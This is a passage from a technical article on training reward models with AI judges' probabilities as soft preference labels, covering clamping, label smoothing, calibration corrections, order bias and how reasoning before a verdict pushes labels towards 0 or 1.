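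They illustrate the bound by using image classifiers of increasing depth as teachers for a small student. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond a depth of 14 layers their probabilities became less reliable and the student's accuracy fell. A more accurate judge may therefore be a worse source of soft labels if it is also more overconfident. The experiment is only suggestive for reward models, because depth may have changed the teachers in other ways.

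### Clamping as label smoothing

Label smoothing mixes each hard label with an equal share for every class. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, write it as

$$y^{\text{smooth}} = (1-\alpha)\,y + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and α sets the strength. For a comparison of two answers, $K$ is 2. With α = 0.8, a label of 1 becomes 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 and a label of 0 becomes 0.4. Clamping to 40–60% gives nearly binary judgements the same values, so for them the two methods amount to the same thing. Clamping to 20–80% corresponds to α = 0.4.

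These are strong settings, as Müller and colleagues mostly used 0.05 or 0.1. On one image dataset, smoothing with α = 0.05 reduced the ECE from 0.150 to 0.024. Better calibration justifies the stronger setting only if the judge is right just 60% of the time or so. Strong smoothing does not have to damage the ranking, though. In another of their experiments, with ten classes, a network's accuracy kept improving up to α = 0.6.

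Smoothed labels can still teach graded rewards, because verdicts may conflict. Suppose that the judge picks A in a share $q$ of the comparisons that the reward model cannot tell apart, where A stands for one kind of answer, such as a polite refusal. The label for A is 0.6 when it wins and 0.4 when it loses, so the average target is

$$0.6\,q + 0.4\,(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2\,q$$

The best gap is the log-odds of this target. Near 0.5, log-odds rise about four times as fast as the probability, so the gap is about $4 \times 0.2\,(q-0.5) = 0.8\,(q-0.5)$. Without clamping, the verdicts act like hard labels drawn with probability $q$, and the gap is $\ln(q/(1-q))$.

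| Share of verdicts for A | Average hard label | Gap from hard labels | Average clamped label | Gap from clamped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | no finite value | 0.60 | 0.41 |

Clamping shrinks the reward gap by a factor of about five at $q = 0.6$ and almost seven at $q = 0.9$. It preserves the order of the gaps, and one could still recover $q$ from the average label. When verdicts are nearly binary, clamping therefore mainly changes the scale of the reward, though it compresses large gaps the most. Reducing the reward scale affects the policy in much the same way as increasing the KL penalty.

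Menon and colleagues describe label smoothing as accepting biased labels in exchange for less variable ones. Clamped verdicts gain less from the lower variability than this suggests, because clamping also shrinks the average push. At the start of training with $q = 0.6$, the average push falls from 0.1 to 0.02 and its standard deviation from 0.49 to 0.098. Both are five times smaller, so the direction of learning is no clearer than before. Clamping does limit how far a fluke can move the scores. In the example by Zhu and colleagues, the one unlucky comparison would put C only 0.41 above A instead of infinitely far above it, though the ranking would still be wrong.

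### What clamping erases from informative labels

*Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation* (2020) describes distillation as adaptive label smoothing. When the judge's original probabilities are informative, soft labels soften doubtful cases more than clear ones. Clamping removes this difference among judgements outside the band.

Judgements of 0.65 and 0.99 should produce reward gaps of 0.62 and 4.60. Clamping to 40–60% changes both labels to 0.6, which makes both gaps 0.41. Clamping preserves distinctions only among near ties, where they matter least for choosing a winner.

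A developer who wants small rewards could apply the smoothing formula to the soft labels instead. With α = 0.8, each probability $p$ becomes $0.4 + 0.2\,p$. This gives the same result as clamping for labels of 0 and 1, but keeps the order of the labels in between.

| Judge's probability | Gap from soft label | Gap after clamping to 40–60% | Gap after smoothing the soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
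| 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Preserving the order of the judge's probabilities is an advantage only if verdicts with higher probabilities are more reliable. If verdicts at 0.99 are no more reliable than those at 0.65, clamping removes a false distinction.

Distinctions lost in training one model can hurt a second model trained on its outputs. Müller and colleagues trained two networks to read handwritten digits, one with label smoothing and one without, and then trained a student network on the outputs of each. The network trained with smoothing made fewer errors than the other (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student made more (0.91% against 0.74%). They attribute this to smoothing, which pulls all examples of a class close together and hides how much each resembles the other classes. A reward model could pass on a similar loss, because the policy is trained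 on its scores. If it has learned to give all clear wins about the same gap, training will do little to move the policy from adequate answers to excellent ones.

Researchers still disagree about how general the problem is. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) agrees that smoothing erases some information within a class, but finds that the relations between classes survive and that smoothed teachers usually still work. This finding is of limited use for preference labels, because they have only two possible outcomes and the information at stake is how the strength of preference differs between examples.

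### Clamped AI labels alongside human labels

Clamping may also shift the balance between sources of data. For example, Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. If the human comparisons were labelled 0 or 1, each initially pushed with a strength of 0.5, five times that of an AI comparison clamped to 40–60%. Multiplying the initial push by the number of comparisons of each kind gives the following shares.

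| AI labels | Initial push per AI comparison | AI share of the total initial push |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 0 or 1, unclamped | 0.5 | 57% |
| Clamped to 20–80% | 0.3 | 45% |
| Clamped to 40–60% | 0.1 | 21% |

The imbalance can reverse what the reward model learns. Suppose the human labels always favour the more compliant answer, the AI labels always favour the more cautious one, and the reward model cannot tell human-labelled prompts from AI-labelled ones. With hard AI labels, the average target for the compliant answer is 0.43, and the reward model scores the cautious answer higher by 0.30. With AI labels clamped to 40–60%, the average target rises to 0.66, and the reward model scores the compliant answer higher by 0.64.

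This case is deliberately extreme. A real reward model takes the prompt as input and can usually distinguish a request for a recipe from a request for a weapon. The conflict should mainly affect qualities that it scores the same way for every prompt, such as length or a friendly tone. Even that effect is an inference from the loss function, since Bai and colleagues didn't vary the mix of human and AI comparisons or measure how clamping changed the influence of each.

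Their published scores don't show the expected shift towards helpfulness either, but the runs with clamped labels also used a different judge, whose better verdicts may have outweighed the weaker push. A developer worried about the balance could count each clamped comparison five times. This would restore the AI labels' initial push, but their target gap would still be 0.41, while the human labels would keep pushing for a larger gap.

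## Are a judge's probabilities accurate enough to serve as labels?

Most judges' raw probabilities are not accurate enough to serve as labels. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that judges are usually overconfident, often badly, when they give a verdict straight away. A simple correction fitted to human verdicts can remove much of the error, but it works reliably only on prompts similar to those the humans judged.

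Bai and colleagues trusted their pretrained judge because *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) had reported that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* showed that further training can damage calibration. The pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on exam questions, but no longer did after the model was tuned on human feedback.

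A plausible reason is that pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, whereas tuning on human feedback rewards answers that people like. That tuning does not penalise a model for giving 0.99 to a verdict that should get 0.8. Most of today's judges have been tuned this way, so the 2022 finding is weak evidence about them.

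### Overconfidence in current judges

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs in which one answer is correct and the other is subtly wrong. In one test, they normalised the token probabilities of the two verdicts and took the larger as the judge's confidence. The table leaves out DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers.

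| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 23% | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 28% | 0.66 | 0.63 |

A judge that assigned 1.0 to every verdict would have a Brier score equal to its error rate. GPT-4.1 comes close, with a Brier score of 0.35 and an error rate of 0.37, and the next four judges are similar. Soft labels from these judges would have been nearly the same as hard labels.

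These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary training data. JudgeBench consists of pairs meant to mislead a judge, and developers have since released several newer generations of models. Four of the seven judges did worse than chance, and the paper doesn't explain why. If the scoring rule counted a verdict as wrong whenever it changed with the order of the answers, part of the measured overconfidence would come from that rule.

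*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) also found large errors, in 490 comparisons. When the judge's token probability for the first answer was below 0.2, it averaged 0.03, but that answer won 31% of the time. A soft label of 0.03 trains the reward model towards a reward gap of −3.48, when the correct gap would be −0.80. The average error across the groups of predictions was 0.27. This average weights every group equally, however few comparisons it contains, so it is less dependable than an ECE of the same size.

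### How the order of the answers distorts the probabilities

Part of the overconfidence comes from the judge's preference for one position, which developers try to cancel by averaging over both orders.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured how much accuracy a judge loses without averaging over both orders. Their judge was built on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with about 27 billion parameters. It lost 8.8 percentage points on RM-Bench, a collection of preference pairs, and 5.4 points on a task in which it saw only one answer and chose between "correct" and "incorrect". The order of the options can therefore sway a judge even when there is only one answer to assess.

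Averaging a judge's probabilities over both orders of the two responses helps calibration as well as accuracy. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) found in *SCOPE* that this average gave a better-calibrated measure of uncertainty than the usual confidence scores.

However, averaging the probabilities from the two orders does not exactly recover what an unbiased judge would have given. Suppose an unbiased judge would give one answer a 0.80 probability of being better, which is a log-odds of 1.39, and being listed first adds 1.5 to an answer's log-odds. The biased judge then gives that answer 0.95 when it is listed first and 0.47 when it is listed second, for an average of 0.71. Averaging the log-odds instead would cancel the bias and return 0.80. If the judge is also overconfident, 0.71 may well be the better label, but that would be a coincidence, and the size of the reduction depends on how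 biased the judge is.

### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Averaging over both orders of the responses doesn't correct a judge that is too confident in each order. The usual remedy is to compare some of the judge's verdicts with human ones and fit a formula that corrects the judge's probabilities.

Temperature scaling uses one parameter, the temperature $T$. It divides the log-odds of each probability $p$ by $T$ and converts the result back:

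$$p' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

Suppose a judge assigned 0.97 to its pick in each of 100 comparisons, and people agreed with it in 83 of them. The log-odds are 3.48 for 0.97 and 1.59 for 0.83, so the right temperature is 3.48 / 1.59 = 2.19. Applied to other judgements, the same temperature gives these labels:

| Judge's probability | Corrected label | Target gap before | Target gap after |
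|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 4.60 | 2.10 |
| 0.97 | 0.83 | 3.48 | 1.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 2.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

A real judge's probabilities vary, so developers can't calculate $T$ with a single division. Instead, they choose the value that minimises the cross-entropy loss between the corrected probabilities and the human verdicts.

Temperature scaling never changes which answer wins, so it has no effect on hard labels. With soft labels, it divides every target reward gap by $T$. If the reward model can match all the labels, this affects the policy in the same way as multiplying the KL penalty by $T$. Temperature scaling does more than this when labels conflict, because the reward model can't match them all, or when the reward model is also trained on human comparisons whose scale stays the same.

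Platt scaling adds a second parameter:

$$p' = \sigma\!\left(a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

Here $a$ has the same role as $1/T$, and $b$ shifts all probabilities up or down. The shift is useful when a judge marks single answers as correct or incorrect, because the judge may be too lenient or too strict overall.

For comparisons averaged over both orders, $b$ should be zero. With $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, a tie at 0.5 would become 0.38 for answer 1. If the developer had numbered the answers the other way round, the same tie would become 0.38 for the other answer. These results contradict each other, so such labels need only the temperature.

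### A correction that failed in other subjects

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested how well a Platt correction fitted on one subject works on others. They took 1,024 answers in each of five subjects, written by four other language models, and had judges estimate the probability that each answer was correct. They fitted the correction's two parameters on the mathematics answers only, then applied them to all five subjects.

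One judge was the Qwen model, with its judgements read from its token probabilities. The other was FxAI-DM, which uses the same underlying model but has an output layer trained to give probabilities for decisions. The authors work for FuturixAI, which built FxAI-DM, so they had an interest in the outcome, although they gave both judges the same prompt, order averaging and fitting procedure. The task was to recognise correct answers, not to predict which answer people prefer.

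| Subject | Correct answers | ECE of token probabilities, raw | Corrected | ECE of FxAI-DM, raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (used for the fit) | 36% | 0.133 | 0.062 | 0.084 | 0.048 |
| General knowledge | 48% | 0.094 | 0.115 | 0.096 | 0.074 |
| Following instructions | 50% | 0.199 | 0.300 | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| Graduate-level science | 39% | 0.100 | 0.110 | 0.118 | 0.088 |
| Programming | 60% | 0.211 | 0.233 | 0.162 | 0.142 |

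The correction halved the error of the token probabilities in mathematics and increased it in every other subject. FxAI-DM improved in all five subjects, though its probabilities for programming remained poor.

The fitted parameters suggest why. For the token probabilities, $a$ was 0.718 and $b$ was −0.799, which turns 0.9 into 0.69 and 0.5 into 0.31. This large downward shift suits a subject where the judge is too generous and only 36% of the answers are correct. The same shift is too large where the judge is less generous or more answers are correct. Preference labels averaged over both orders need no shift, so their corrections may carry over better to other subjects. But the slope $a$ can still differ between subjects, and this experiment didn't test comparisons.

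A low ECE after correction doesn't mean that the labels are informative. After a correction fitted on 100 answers pooled from all five subjects, the token probabilities had an ECE of 0.059 and a Brier score of 0.222. About 47% of the answers were correct, so a judge that always gave 0.47 would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.249. The corrected judge was therefore only slightly more useful than a constant.

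Scaling cannot supply the missing information, because it stretches or shifts the probabilities without changing their order. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that three Qwen3.5 models gave higher token probabilities to their wrong verdicts than to their right ones. Scaling would not correct this, so for such judges hard labels would be safer than soft ones at any temperature. These models wrote out a series of checks before the verdict, and judges that answer immediately may behave differently.

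### How many human verdicts does the fit need?

Correcting a judge's probabilities with a few labelled answers from the subject where it will be used can work better than correcting them with many from another subject. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied 1,176 cases of transferring a correction from one subject to another, using thirteen judges and eight subjects. Platt scaling fitted in the old subject had a harm rate of 0.34, while temperature scaling fitted on just 16 labelled answers from the new subject had a harm rate of 0.09. Most of the judges were small, and all stated their confidence as a number, so the exact rates may not hold for token probabilities.

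Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, no method that sees only unlabelled data from the new subject can guarantee good calibration there. Comparing the judge's accuracy in the two subjects isn't a reliable check either, because the difference in accuracy was only weakly related to the failure of a correction. The correlation was 0.25, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers.

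Sixteen verdicts are enough to avoid the worst mistakes, but not to determine a temperature precisely. Even in the example with 83 agreements out of 100, the true agreement rate could by chance be anywhere between about 76% and 90%, which corresponds to temperatures between 3.1 and 1.5. With 1,000 verdicts and the same share of agreements, the temperature range narrows to between 2.4 and 2.0. At Lee and colleagues' estimate of $0.67 per human label, 1,000 verdicts cost about $670. That is much less than the cost of labelling a whole training set by hand, but a developer whose prompts cover many subjects may have to pay it several times.

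Agnihotri and Kapoor's results suggest a similar number. Refitting on 100 programming answers reduced FxAI-DM's ECE on programming from 0.142 to 0.090, and it helped in 19 of 20 random splits of the data.

The most encouraging evidence for preferences comes from *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026). Its judges scored both answers, shown in both orders, and a function fitted to human comparisons converted the average difference in scores into a probability. Seven of the eight judges then had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.06, while Qwen3.5-27B remained overconfident, with an ECE of 0.10. The fit excluded comparisons that people had called ties, but the method also applies it to near-ties, where soft and hard labels differ most.

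### What should the label predict?

All these corrections adjust the judge's probabilities towards an outside standard, so the correct label depends on which standard is used. The standard could be the one correct answer, the answer most raters prefer, or the share of raters who prefer each answer.

Suppose 70% of people would prefer the first answer in each of 100 comparisons, and the judge gives that answer a probability of 0.7 every time. If a developer checks each label against one randomly chosen person, the judge is right about 70 times and is perfectly calibrated. If the developer instead asks many people about each pair and keeps only the majority verdict, the judge is right all 100 times with a confidence of only 0.7. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.30, and it looks badly underconfident. A correction fitted to the majority verdicts would push all the labels towards 1.

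*DualEval* (2026) shows the same effect in real data. Its predicted preferences had an ECE of 0.01 to 0.03 against graded targets, and 0.07 to 0.16 against those targets rounded to 0 or 1. The targets came from scores rather than human votes, but the arithmetic is the same.

For matters of taste, the natural target for the judge's probability is the share of raters who prefer the first answer, because in the Bradley-Terry model the label is the probability that a person prefers that answer. Fitting the temperature to this target takes only one vote per comparison, rather than many votes on each pair, as long as the votes come from a representative group of people.

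For matters of fact, the share of raters who prefer a response can be the wrong target. If 30% of raters prefer a faulty proof because it is well written, they are mistaken, and a label of 0.7 would build their mistake into the reward. It makes more sense here to calibrate the judge against the correct answer. However, a temperature fitted on a benchmark such as JudgeBench corrects the judge's estimates of correctness, and may not suit judgements of tone or helpfulness.

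### A judge's doubt and people's disagreement

Even a well-calibrated 0.6 can reflect either the judge's uncertainty or disagreement among people. A judge comparing two programs may be unable to identify which one contains a bug, although every expert would agree once the bug was found. A stronger judge or a test run could remove that uncertainty. When comparing a formal reply with a casual one, the judge may instead give 0.6 because about 60% of people prefer the formal version, and improving the judge would not remove that disagreement.

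Temperature scaling treats the two cases alike, but the difference matters when a developer decides whether to get another label. An expert would give the two programs a much better label, but asking one more rater about the two replies would only replace a good estimate of the share with a single vote.

*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026), a study of images, suggests that a model's uncertainty may not reflect human disagreement. In the study, 480 people labelled pictures of digits, with about six people per picture, by answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. Some pictures were ordinary handwriting, while others were artificial blends of two digits, which already had labels from an image classifier.

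People's majority verdict differed from the existing label for about 3% of the handwritten digits and about 33% of the blends. The second figure probably exaggerates the classifier's faults, because the makers of the blends drew each label at random from the classifier's probabilities. Even with a perfect classifier, an evenly split picture would often get the less popular label. But networks trained on the classifier's labels also failed to reflect human uncertainty, unlike networks trained on people's soft labels.

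Asking several people improves the labels by correcting mistakes, even if one keeps only the majority verdict. To separate this benefit from that of soft labels, Pavlovic and colleagues compared networks trained on the new majority verdicts with networks trained on the full soft labels. The soft labels improved accuracy somewhat, but their main advantage was better calibration on difficult pictures.

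These were small networks that sorted pictures into ten classes, and the labels came from an image classifier rather than a language model. The result is a good reason to check a judge's soft labels against several human votes per pair, but it doesn't show that those labels would be inaccurate.

### When the provider hides the token probabilities

Many developers can't read a judge's token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them and that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so only OpenAI's GPT models still provided them among the three commercial families in the study. Even when they are available, the probabilities may be of little use. Qi and colleagues note that they rise above 0.999 when the judge has to reply in JSON.

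The easiest alternative is to ask the judge to state its confidence as a number. Researchers long considered this the worse method, because models overstate their confidence and favour round numbers, but recent comparisons are more favourable. In Tian and colleagues' tests, stated confidence had a lower ECE than token probabilities for six of the seven judges in the table above. For GPT-4.1, for example, the ECE was 0.26 instead of 0.34. On the 490 comparisons in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, stated probabilities reduced the average error from 0.27 to 0.12.

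An error of 0.12 is still large for a training label. When the judge in that test gave the first answer a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 (0.69 on average), that answer won only 46% of the time, so a soft label would have favoured the wrong side. Hsiao reports better results for newer models, particularly when the prompt warns the judge about overconfidence and asks it to argue both sides. However, those judges rated single answers and wrote out their reasoning first. Developers can use temperature scaling to correct stated probabilities too.

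Another option is to ask for the verdict many times and use the share of replies that pick each answer. If the judge answers immediately, this adds no information beyond the token probabilities. At a sampling temperature of 1, the share is a noisy estimate of the hidden token probability, with a standard error of about 0.12 for ten replies when the true probability is 0.83. A lower temperature makes the estimate more extreme. At 0.7, which Tian and colleagues used, a token probability of 0.90 gives an expected share of 0.96. Repeated sampling gave GPT-4o an ECE of 0.47, slightly worse than the 0.45 from its token probabilities.

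Asking several different judges can supply information that asking one judge repeatedly cannot. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) combines plain verdicts by weighting each judge by its record on labelled comparisons. A judge that was right in 80 of 100 cases gets a weight of ln(81/21), or 1.35. If two judges with this record pick answer 1 and a third picks answer 2, subtracting the third judge's weight from the other two leaves 1.35, which gives answer 1 a probability of 0.79. This calculation assumes that the judges make mistakes independently, but similar models often share weaknesses, so Li then corrects the combined probability with Platt scaling and a more flexible variant. On four benchmarks, keeping all the judges gave better probabilities than keeping only the five most accurate ones.

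Developers who run an open model themselves can use its internal activations as well as its token probabilities. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts from the judge's activations whether its verdict is right. For a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters, the probe had an ECE of 0.047 on human preferences, against 0.121 for the judge's stated confidence. On RewardBench, an easier benchmark not used to train the probe, the probe did worse than stated confidence, at 0.067 against 0.045, because it was too cautious about verdicts that were mostly right. Like temperature scaling, a probe needs labelled verdicts, and it may need new ones whenever the developer retrains the judge.

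## Why does reasoning before the verdict push labels towards 0 or 1, and what are the remedies?

Reasoning pushes labels towards 0 or 1 because the judge usually names the winner in its reasoning, and the verdict just repeats it. Developers can recover some of the lost uncertainty by sampling several lines of reasoning, asking the judge how sure it is, or having it answer without reasoning first. Clamping and temperature scaling make the labels less extreme but can't restore the difference between a clear win and a near tie.

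### The verdict repeats the reasoning

When a judge answers immediately, the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" depend only on the prompt. When it reasons first, they also depend on the reasoning it has just written. If that reasoning ends with "so response A is better", the judge will give "A" a probability close to 1, because "B" would contradict the previous sentence. This probability measures how well the verdict fits the reasoning rather than how likely A is to be the better answer.

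The judge's uncertainty now lies in which reasoning it happens to write. If $c$ stands for one possible chain of thought, the overall probability of a verdict for A is

$$P(A)=\sum_{c} P(c)\,P(A\mid c)$$

Suppose a judge is comparing two summaries, A and B. In 60% of its reasoning chains it focuses on accuracy and gives A a probability of 0.99. In the other 40% it focuses on readability and gives A a probability of 0.01. The overall probability for A is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60, but a developer who reads the verdict token's probability after a single chain will see either 0.99 or 0.01.

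If the developer samples that chain at random, the result is practically a hard label drawn with a probability of 0.6. Over many similar comparisons, such labels teach the same reward gap as soft labels, but with more noise. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, would instead produce the same chain every time, so if that chain were about accuracy, the readability argument would never influence a label. Lee and colleagues used greedy decoding for the reasoning behind their labels.

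### How far the probabilities collapse

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured the effect with GPT-4o and three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters as judges. Each judge gave its verdict either immediately or after a short explanation. The test pairs came from RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs with a verified better answer, and MT-Bench, which has 1,814 pairs with human votes.

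The table covers two of the judges in the usual format for preference labels, where the judge sees both answers and names the better one. The spread is the standard deviation of the verdict, counting A as 1 and B as 0, so it is 0.5 for an even split and 0 for complete certainty. The squared error is the Brier score, except that on MT-Bench the target is the average of the human votes. Each cell gives the value without reasoning, then with it.

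| Judge and benchmark | Spread | Accuracy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 0.065 → 0.002 | 90.5% → 88.6% | 0.077 → 0.094 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 0.114 → 0.012 | 85.9% → 87.3% | 0.101 → 0.136 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 0.318 → 0.215 | 68.6% → 74.2% | 0.214 → 0.187 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 0.331 → 0.186 | 76.5% → 80.0% | 0.135 → 0.126 |

If the spread were the same for every comparison, a spread of 0.065 would correspond to a probability of 0.996, and 0.002 to 0.999996. GPT-4o was therefore very confident on average even without reasoning, although it may have been undecided on a minority of comparisons. Llama's spread shrank much less, so the severity of the collapse varies between judges.

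Accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a judge should reason before its verdict. On MT-Bench, reasoning helped GPT-4o pick the winner more often on pairs where people were unanimous, but it moved the model's probabilities further from the human votes across all pairs. GPT-4o's reasoned verdicts are therefore better for hard labels, and its immediate verdicts are better for soft labels. For Llama, reasoning improved both accuracy on the unanimous pairs and closeness to the human votes.

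The collapse also affects labels averaged over both orders of the answers. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's probabilities for the two orders differed by 0.086 on average with reasoning and by 0.087 without it, but the average *squared* difference was 0.083 with reasoning and only 0.037 without. Squaring shrinks every difference between 0 and 1 but leaves a difference of 1 unchanged, so with reasoning nearly all of the effect came from complete reversals. The averaged labels must have been almost entirely 0, 0.5 or 1, with 0.5 in roughly 8% of cases. Without reasoning, the effect came from smaller but more frequent shifts in probability.

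### Using the whole distribution

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the probabilities are worth keeping by comparing the mean of each judge's distribution with its most likely verdict. They did this for all four judges, with and without reasoning. The judges named the better answer and also scored answers from 1 to 9, either separately or both in one prompt. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

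When the judge names the better answer, most of the benefit of averaging probabilities rather than verdicts comes from pairs where swapping the order of the answers changes the verdict. Averaging two conflicting verdicts produces a tie, whereas averaging the probabilities favours the more confident verdict. When the judge reasoned first, averaging probabilities raised Llama's accuracy on RewardBench from 68.9% to 74.2%. GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 88.4% to 88.6%, as one would expect when both verdicts are almost certain.

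These results support soft labels only indirectly, because the study measured the judges' accuracy and trained no reward models. All four judges date from 2024, so the collapse may be larger or smaller in current ones.

### Is the reasoning worth having?

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning often harms judges, but this applies mainly to scoring. In the two scoring formats, the mean was more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. When the judges had to pick the better of two answers instead, reasoning helped in seven of the eight combinations of judge and benchmark, all except GPT-4o on RewardBench. Prometheus-2-7B, one of the small judges, was right on 75.4% of the MT-Bench pairs with reasoning and on 33.4% without it, which is worse than guessing. Preference labels usually come from picking the better answer, so these results matter more here than the scoring results.

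Google's earlier experiments with PaLM 2 found smaller gains. The table shows how often the judge agreed with people, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Instructions to the judge | Summarisation | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.1% → 77.5% | 67.8% → 69.1% | 69.4% → 70.6% |
| Detailed | 77.4% → 78.0% | 67.6% → 67.8% | 70.1% → 70.1% |

Each figure comes from 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons and has a standard error of 0.7 to 0.8 points, so none of these differences is strong evidence on its own. Reasoning added little once the instructions were detailed, so the two may partly substitute for each other.

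Lee and colleagues also trained reward models on two of these sets of summarisation labels. The model trained on labels from short instructions without reasoning matched 77.9% of held-out human preferences. The model trained on labels from detailed instructions with reasoning matched only 74.2%, although its labels were more accurate. Harder labels may have made the second model worse at ranking, but the instructions changed too. Raters also preferred the policy trained with the second model, which is evidence against the idea that reasoning simply makes labels worse.

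The strongest results in favour of reasoning come from models designed to reason. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen 3 models, which have a "thinking" mode that developers can switch on or off. The table shows the accuracy of the largest, with 4 billion parameters, on the four parts of RewardBench.

| Type of comparison | Thinking off | Thinking on | Computation with thinking on |
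|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 1.5 times |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 1.9 times |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 1.5 times |
| Mathematics and code | 77.1% | 96.1% | 2.5 times |

The gains were largest where the judge had something to work out, such as whether a proof contains an error. Thinking also made the verdicts depend less on the order of the answers. In a sample of 1,000 comparisons, consistency when the order changed rose from 83% to 91%. Taking the best of several immediate verdicts tripled the computation but improved average accuracy by less than one point, so the benefit came from the reasoning itself rather than from using more computation. Jayarao and colleagues report accuracy and consistency in these tests, but neither measures whether the probabilities became more extreme.

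### Fluent reasoning can mislead a judge

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) examines a related risk. Judges decided whether an answer was correct after seeing either the answer alone or the answer with the reasoning of the model that wrote it. In one test, Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. As the judge, the same model accepted 57.8% of the answers when it saw only the answers and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead accepted fewer answers with the reasoning (18.8%) than without it (43.0%), and its verdicts were correct more often (84.0% against 75.8%).

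Tu and colleagues use "overconfidence" to mean accepting wrong answers, not having miscalibrated probabilities. The reasoning also came from the model that wrote the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that a judge's own reasoning makes it overconfident. It does show that weak judges tend to accept fluent text in their prompt even when it is wrong. A judge that makes a mistake in its own reasoning has similar text in its context when it reaches the verdict. This could be why Qi and colleagues found that, after three Qwen3.5 judges had written out their checks, token probabilities were higher on their wrong verdicts than on their right ones.

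### What each remedy does to an easy and a close comparison

Suppose a judge would choose answer A in 98% of its possible chains of thought for an easy comparison and in 65% for a close one. The developer samples one chain for each comparison, and both end with a verdict for A.

| Remedy | Label for the easy comparison | Label for the close comparison |
|---|---|---|
| None | almost 1 | almost 1 |
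| Clamping to 40–60% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Temperature scaling, for a judge that is right 83% of the time | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Averaging five new chains | 1 in 90% of cases | 0.6 or 0.8 in 65% of cases |
| Averaging very many chains | 0.98 | 0.65 |

Averaging separates the two comparisons because it is the only remedy in the table that collects new information about them. Asking for a stated confidence or dropping the reasoning may also separate them, but how well depends on the judge.

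### Averaging over several chains

The developer samples several chains of reasoning for each order of the answers, reads the verdict probability after each chain, and averages the probabilities. Since each probability is almost 0 or 1, this is nearly the same as counting how many chains favour each answer.

Five chains can only give the labels 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If four of them favour A, the label is 0.8, with a standard error of

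$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{5}}\approx 0.18$$

This is a large error for a training target. If one chain reaches the opposite verdict, the label changes from 0.8 to 0.6 and the target reward gap from 1.39 to 0.41. Using 16 chains reduces the standard error to 0.10, and using 64 reduces it to 0.05.

Unanimous votes still give a label of 0 or 1. If 83% of all possible chains favour A, five sampled chains will all favour it 39% of the time, which gives a label of 1 and no finite target gap. A common fix is to add one imaginary vote for each answer. Five votes out of five then become 6/7, or 0.86, and four out of five become 5/7, or 0.71.

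Averaging can't reveal an error that the judge makes in every chain. If the judge always mistakes length for quality, every chain will favour the longer answer, and sampling more chains will only make the wrong label look more certain.

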